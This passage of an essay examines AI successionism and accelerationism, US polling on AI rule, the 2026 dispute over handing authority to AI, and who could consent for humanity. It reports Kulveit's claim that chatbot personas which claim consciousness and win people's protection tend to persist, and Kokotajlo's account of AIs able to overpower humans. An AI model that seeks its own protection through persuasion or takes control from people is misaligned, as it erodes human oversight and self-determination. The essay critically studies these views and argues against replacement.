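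He holds this view partly because he doesn't expect us to have much choice. He told TechTarget that humanity would probably "fade out" soon after AGI arrived, and hoped that we could at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Someone who is sure of that has good reason to care what comes next, but it doesn't follow that humanity's fading out would be good.

The people at the New York symposium wanted different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said AI had learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on. But libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would say humanity had survived if only the books were left.

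### A universe that favours intelligence

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as "Based Beff Jezos" and calls it a "meta-religion", according to Vox. An e/acc website said its writers had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

Verdon's argument starts with an idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and spread more of that energy. This might help to explain how life began. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Verdon's conclusion that futures are much more likely if matter in them captures more energy and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). He says that e/acc aims to help this process along.

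Even if Verdon is right about what the universe favours, it doesn't follow that this is good. Evolution favoured the smallpox virus for centuries, and people were right to eradicate it. If the goal were to spread energy, we ought to prefer a hydrogen bomb to any city, because the bomb turns energy into entropy faster. Verdon's followers presumably don't prefer the bomb, which suggests that they value the knowledge and prosperity that have come with technology. They can defend those without mentioning entropy.

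In the 1990s, the English philosopher Nick Land, a major influence on earlier accelerationists, described capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human society. He wrote in the essay "Meltdown" (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He later argued that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake will defeat minds that use it for something else.

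That doesn't seem to follow. A mind that wanted to protect humans could also spend its first thousand years becoming as intelligent as possible, and would fall behind only by whatever resources it used to protect them. The earlier calculation about considerate and ruthless minds showed that this difference might be tiny. The objection to Verdon's argument also applies to Land's. A universe full of minds that only made themselves cleverer might be the result of fair competition and still be a waste.

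Many people who call themselves accelerationists don't want humanity to be replaced. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he wrote in his manifesto that humans will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He seems to want faster progress with people in charge. Counting every admirer of e/acc as a successionist would greatly exaggerate the number of successionists.

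### Is it speciesist to object?

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human, and the disagreement apparently ended their friendship.

"Speciesism" means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, as racists do because of race. Page's charge of speciesism would be fair against anyone who thought that a digital mind's pain didn't matter simply because the mind was digital. But people can take that pain seriously and still refuse to give up their homes or their future, because treating two groups as equals doesn't require either to disappear for the other's benefit.

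Scott Alexander tests the charge in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) by imagining an alien fleet on its way to Earth. The aliens are far more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, but we intercept messages showing that they plan to kill everyone and take our resources. Alexander thinks that even Page would stop them if we found a way. He also asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out, which it obviously wasn't. Aliens who would kill us for our resources are also less superior than they think.

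This argument relies on rights to life, liberty and property, which aliens would have too if we attacked them. Bernard Williams's argument for resisting aliens depends instead on loyalty to our own species. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

Even a peaceful transition would need people's consent. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. Shiller avoids this problem by letting everyone decide about their own children. But if AI companies build successors that take over the economy, people who never agreed could lose their livelihoods and might stop having children because they couldn't afford them. Even without violence, that wouldn't be the voluntary extinction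 Shiller describes.

A successionist could reply that no large change in history has waited for everyone's consent. Nobody voted on the Industrial Revolution, and most people alive now are better off because of it. But they are descendants of the people who lived through it, and replacement would leave no human descendants to benefit. Replacement also couldn't be undone if it proved to be a mistake, whereas if we kept humanity going, we could still choose replacement later if we found it was better. Kulveit adds that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that we might destroy something important without knowing it was there.

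### Which successors would we get?

Shiller assumes that we can make our successors wise, loyal and good-humored. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile" gives a reason to doubt this, though Carlsmith questions its argument. If leaving out a single human value could ruin the future, designers would have to get every one right. Yudkowsky has compared getting nearly all of them right to dialing a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

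Successionists often reply that this judges the future by human standards, and that successors could have good values of their own. But Shiller and Faggella also use human standards when they promise joy, wisdom or bliss, which humans already value. They may be right that successors would find other good things that we can't imagine. They still need a reason to think these things would be good, since being unimaginable doesn't make something good.

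A better reply is that values may be less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. People in different societies value different things, and we don't usually think a foreign country's way of life is worthless. Alexander would be fairly content with a future in which AIs spread through the galaxy, quarrel over politics, put up monuments and make art that we would understand about as well as a caveman would understand James Joyce. In his bleak version, an unconscious AI that makes paperclips takes over and destroys even the records of human history for their atoms. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere in between.

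Alexander would judge a successor by whether it was conscious, whether it consisted of many distinct individuals or one vast mind, and whether it cared about art, science and philosophy for their own sake. An AI built to make paperclips would study physics, but only to make more paperclips. Music might be even less likely to survive, since in humans it may be an accidental product of how our brains developed. He concludes that the AIs he would trust with the future won't appear unless somebody works to create them.

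This doubt lowers the expected value of replacement. Suppose that successors have a 50% chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 10% chance of having lives as good as Shiller imagines, and that their lives are otherwise worth nothing. Replacement then has an expected value of 8,000 billion × 0.5 × 0.1, or 400 billion, which is less than the 500 billion for humans alone. If some of the failures were conscious and miserable, it would be lower still. In this calculation, sharing the world still looks better than replacement, but only if successors with bad values would leave humans alone. If they wouldn't, fragility is an argument against creating any successors until we know how to give them good values.

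Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of successor might be good someday, then acting on the stronger claim that the successors we are likely to get if nobody intervenes will be good. Shiller assumes careful designers who want their creations to have good lives, but companies racing to sell AI have other goals too, so arguments like his support only the modest claim.

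### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Successionism seems more popular among people who work on AI than its arguments would suggest. Vox reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, though they didn't necessarily agree with the idea. According to Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun found that some people building AI in San Francisco believe they are making humanity's worthy successor, while others are motivated by optimism about humanity or by fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls people who are relaxed about replacement the "cheerful apocalyptics".

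Kulveit argued in 2025 that believing replacement would be better relieves a painful conflict. Most people who build AI know the basic argument that much more powerful minds might not stay under human control, yet they keep making those minds more powerful. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. It is also sad to think that your skills will soon be worthless, and frightening to think that everyone might die. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and several centuries of progress have taught them that new technology usually makes life better.

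Successionism can remove all these tensions at once, so it should spread easily whether or not it is true. If AI is our rightful heir, the person building it is a hero, obsolescence is part of a grand plan, and the future will be good even if no humans are in it. Kulveit doesn't think anyone had to design the belief for this purpose. People combine existing ideas, such as contempt for humanity, the campaign against speciesism, the picture of AI as our children and the celebration of strength over weakness, and they repeat the combinations that feel best.

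AI may now be helping to spread these views. Kulveit expects that among unmoderated chatbots, personas that claim to be conscious and win people's protection will outlast those that don't. He notes that some people already campaign for the rights of ChatGPT personas they have grown attached to, and warns that an AI's skill at persuading us is poor evidence that it deserves the future.

Successionism could still be right even if all this is true. Kulveit accepts this, and he separates his explanation of why the belief spreads from his reasons for thinking it false. Nearly any belief can be explained in a similar way, so having a comforting motive for a belief doesn't show that it is false. People who warn that AI will kill everyone can also see themselves as heroes, and people who defend humanity have an obvious interest in thinking that humans are special. Shiller gives this second kind of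 explanation when he suggests that we resist replacement out of the same kind of attachment that biases people towards their own sex or race.

Kulveit's account also explains a lab researcher who cheerfully accepts extinction better than it explains Shiller, who reached his conclusion by applying principles about future generations that many philosophers already held. If the account is right, these ideas should appeal more to people the closer they are to building advanced AI, which a survey could check. If builders were much more sympathetic to replacement than philosophers who knew the same arguments, the builders' agreement would count for less as evidence, though the arguments themselves would be no weaker.

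## What do people want, and who would decide?

Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans would reject changes much less drastic than the voluntary extinction Shiller describes. They don't want AI to run the world, even if they get to live in it.

### What people told the pollsters

Blue Rose Research, a US polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarizes the answers:

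| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Chance can shift a figure by about two points in a random sample of this size, so it can't explain any of the majorities. If the same people answered every question, at least 23% want humans to make all the major decisions but didn't say that superintelligent agents shouldn't exist. These people may want such agents to work for humans or advise them.

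Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI even if it goes well. That may be too strong, because people who hear about a good future don't necessarily believe in it. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults in September whether AI might destroy humanity. Of those, 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Many of Blue Rose's respondents probably shared this fear and had it in mind when they answered.

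Other polls also show little wish to put AI in charge. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring and found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Low use of AI doesn't explain this distrust. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a US poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that the highest-rated reasons against advanced AI concerned human extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

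Uploading has had less attention. In 2018 the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published four studies, with 952 participants in total, on how people judge someone who uploads his mind. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval, while people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared a lot about purity were more likely to condemn it. People who feared death or condemned suicide were more accepting, which suggests they don't share Pigliucci's view that uploading is suicide. The studies measured moral judgments about somebody else, so they don't show how many people would upload themselves.

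In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction worst, but only about 23% thought the difference between 80% and everyone was greater than the difference between nobody and 80%. The share rose to about 77% when the researchers said that any survivors would have a very long and much better future.

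So people seem to think mainly about the deaths unless someone reminds them of what humanity would miss. In another version of the experiment, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, and about 47% thought the last step was the worse one, twice as many as in the original. This counts against a successionist's hope that people who focus on the deaths would accept a painless replacement, though the study was about catastrophes and didn't include happy successors.

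### How far to trust the answers

The number of Americans who say they want to halt AI depends on the options the pollster gives them. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, taken in the same month as Public First's.

| Pollster | Respondents | Choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, September | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
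| Data for Progress, September | Over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI until there are rules, and to ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Blue Rose, November | Slightly over 2,000 adults | A button that stops AI from advancing | 58% would push it |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The polls probably differ because of how the questions were worded, since the public is unlikely to have changed its mind this often in three months. Public First reminded people of the benefits they would give up, while Data for Progress described a temporary pause with a purpose.

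Questions about rights show a similar gap. The Sentience Institute, a US research group, found in 2023 that 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, though 69% also wanted to ban its development. Blue Rose found that 72% opposed legal rights, so at most 28% were in favor. Opinion may have hardened since 2023, but the word "sentient" probably matters too, since it implies that the AI can suffer.

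Economists have long known about these problems. University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon* explains that answers to hypothetical questions change too much when the wording changes trivially and too little when the substance changes. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000. Someone who rejects rule by AI might likewise give the same answer whether it would last for a year or forever, though that difference is crucial to most of the arguments about replacement. Pollsters could check by asking half the sample about a year and the other half about forever.

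People may also have thought little about the subject. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. Public First did its fieldwork in September, while warnings from Anthropic employees were in the news, which may have affected the answers. A bigger sample doesn't fix these problems. Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* has answers from 14,866 people, but they chose to take a survey that accompanied a book on AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

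Across differently worded poll questions, most Americans say they don't want AI to make the big decisions. That consistency makes the polls more reliable about the general direction of opinion, but they can't show what people would accept after living with such an AI for ten years, or whether people would refuse to upload when they were dying.

They also mix what people want with what they expect. *Why They Disagree* compared 9,182 pairs of podcast guests' conclusions about existential risk, each pairing an optimist's with a pessimist's, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The speakers disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. If the public is similar, some people would drop their support for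 AI, or their opposition to it, if they changed their minds about whether it is safe.

### The dispute over handing over control

In October 2026 Scott Alexander complained that critics were confusing handoverism with successionism, which he opposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* explains that handoverists put human interests first but think trustworthy AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander sees government as a service, and thinks that if machines can collect rubbish better than people, they may someday make laws better too.

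His mildest proposal is robot soldiers loyal to democracy itself, so that no president could use them to seize power. A stronger proposal would let an AI run for president. In a third, each citizen would train an AI to negotiate and vote on their behalf, and could overrule it. Teslo thinks Alexander favors the fifth and strongest, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is on their side and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

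Voters could remove an AI president at the next election, provided the robot soldiers respected the result, but they could not do this under the strongest proposal. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might hand decisions back to humans, and that people should therefore keep their own institutions working. That is sensible, but it gives people no way to make the AIs hand decisions back.

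None of these proposals involves humans dying out, and far fewer people seem willing to accept that. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about one man who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AI surpassed them. She didn't think most people in AI agreed with him.

The dispute became public on 25 November, when the news site Axios reported on opinion inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Dario Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Rivals had already been criticizing such views. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that nobody should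 be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei called the accusation absurd. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He also distinguished an AI that runs the world from one that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, said that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

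Amodei's earlier remarks mostly fit this denial. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could mean surgery rather than government. In late 2024 he predicted that AIs would be leaders and give orders to humans, but he didn't say they should. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Amodei doesn't think AI industry leaders, including himself, should be in charge of the technology's future. The evidence that fits the denial least well is an old internal slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete attributes the slide to another founder, Jared Kaplan. Zvi Mowshowitz knows of no public statement by Amodei that contradicts the denial.

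The case that Amodei wants a handover is weak, but the worry that his company, like its rivals, is helping to bring one about is harder to dismiss. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AIs become able to overpower them and they have to rely on the AIs not to. They hand over decisions when AIs make the important choices, officially or in practice. Trust may be handed over much earlier than decisions, so a company could oppose government by AI and still build AIs so powerful that humans could govern only with their permission.

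Researchers at the companies gave different replies. Boaz Barak wants people to use trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep any dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz points out that this plan requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know how to set one. roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but in practice organizations that commit to AI succeed and end up handing more of themselves over to it, whatever their original goals.

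Anthropic's own figures illustrate roon's point. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei says it wouldn't be safe to let Claude build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision, but he hasn't said how much supervision is enough.

### Who can consent for the species?

An adult who uploads mainly risks their own life, and everyone else can still refuse. Nobody has the authority to accept that risk for humanity. People not yet born can't consent to anything, but their lack of consent can't rule out every choice that affects them, because refusing new technology affects them too. They might have wanted to live to 300, for example. But they could reverse a ban on enhancement, and they couldn't reverse humanity's replacement or a complete handover of control.

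Leaving the choice to individuals, as transhumanists prefer, works for a brain implant that helps a paralyzed person, and perhaps for uploading at the end of life. Obsolete similarly allows individuals to hand particular decisions to AI, but treats this as very different from a few technologists choosing permanently for everyone. The main objection to relying on individual liberty is that separate choices can produce a result nobody chose, as in the example of the population that uploads. If copied minds had driven wages down, some of those people might have uploaded only because they couldn't afford to refuse.

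A democratic vote would at least decide the combined result openly. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026), Erik Hoel recalls that the passengers on Flight 93, hijacked on 11 September 2001, voted before they fought back. He wants American voters and their representatives to take control of AI from the companies now. Obsolete argues that a legitimate process would have to start with whether to build AI that can replace human labor at all. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, but the company decided how to use their answers.

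A majority can't consent to replacement for the minority. If 51% of 8 billion people voted for replacement, 3.9 billion would have voted against it. A vote in one country would have even less authority over the rest of the world. Americans, for example, are only about 4% of humanity. This objection is weaker against a vote to hold back, since people can vote again later.

Annas and colleagues wanted a treaty to protect the species because a treaty could cover many countries. Some of the public may support this. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a Public First poll in the US, Canada and four European countries. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and majorities in several countries would accept falling behind if that made development safer.

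The main difficulty is getting rival governments to agree. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* says a safer approach is technically feasible, but notes that American companies are at odds with their own government, and that America is at odds with China. Amodei has suggested oversight by a combination of democratically elected governments. He expects this would take years to arrange, but also thinks AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive next year. A treaty would also represent governments, and many governments don't answer to voters.

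Postponing the decision would leave it to people who knew more about the risks. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, describes a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The usual objection is that nobody wants to slow down first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks, but its safety rules let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Amodei says companies would need an exemption from competition law to slow down together.

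Governments could force a delay, but that might leave very few humans in control of AI. According to The Harvard Salient, Dean Ball's defense of human primacy included restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalizing the industry. Delay would also harm some people alive now who wouldn't have consented to it. About 60 million people die each year, and without a delay some of them would have taken even a small chance on uploading, or lived long enough for AI to find a cure.
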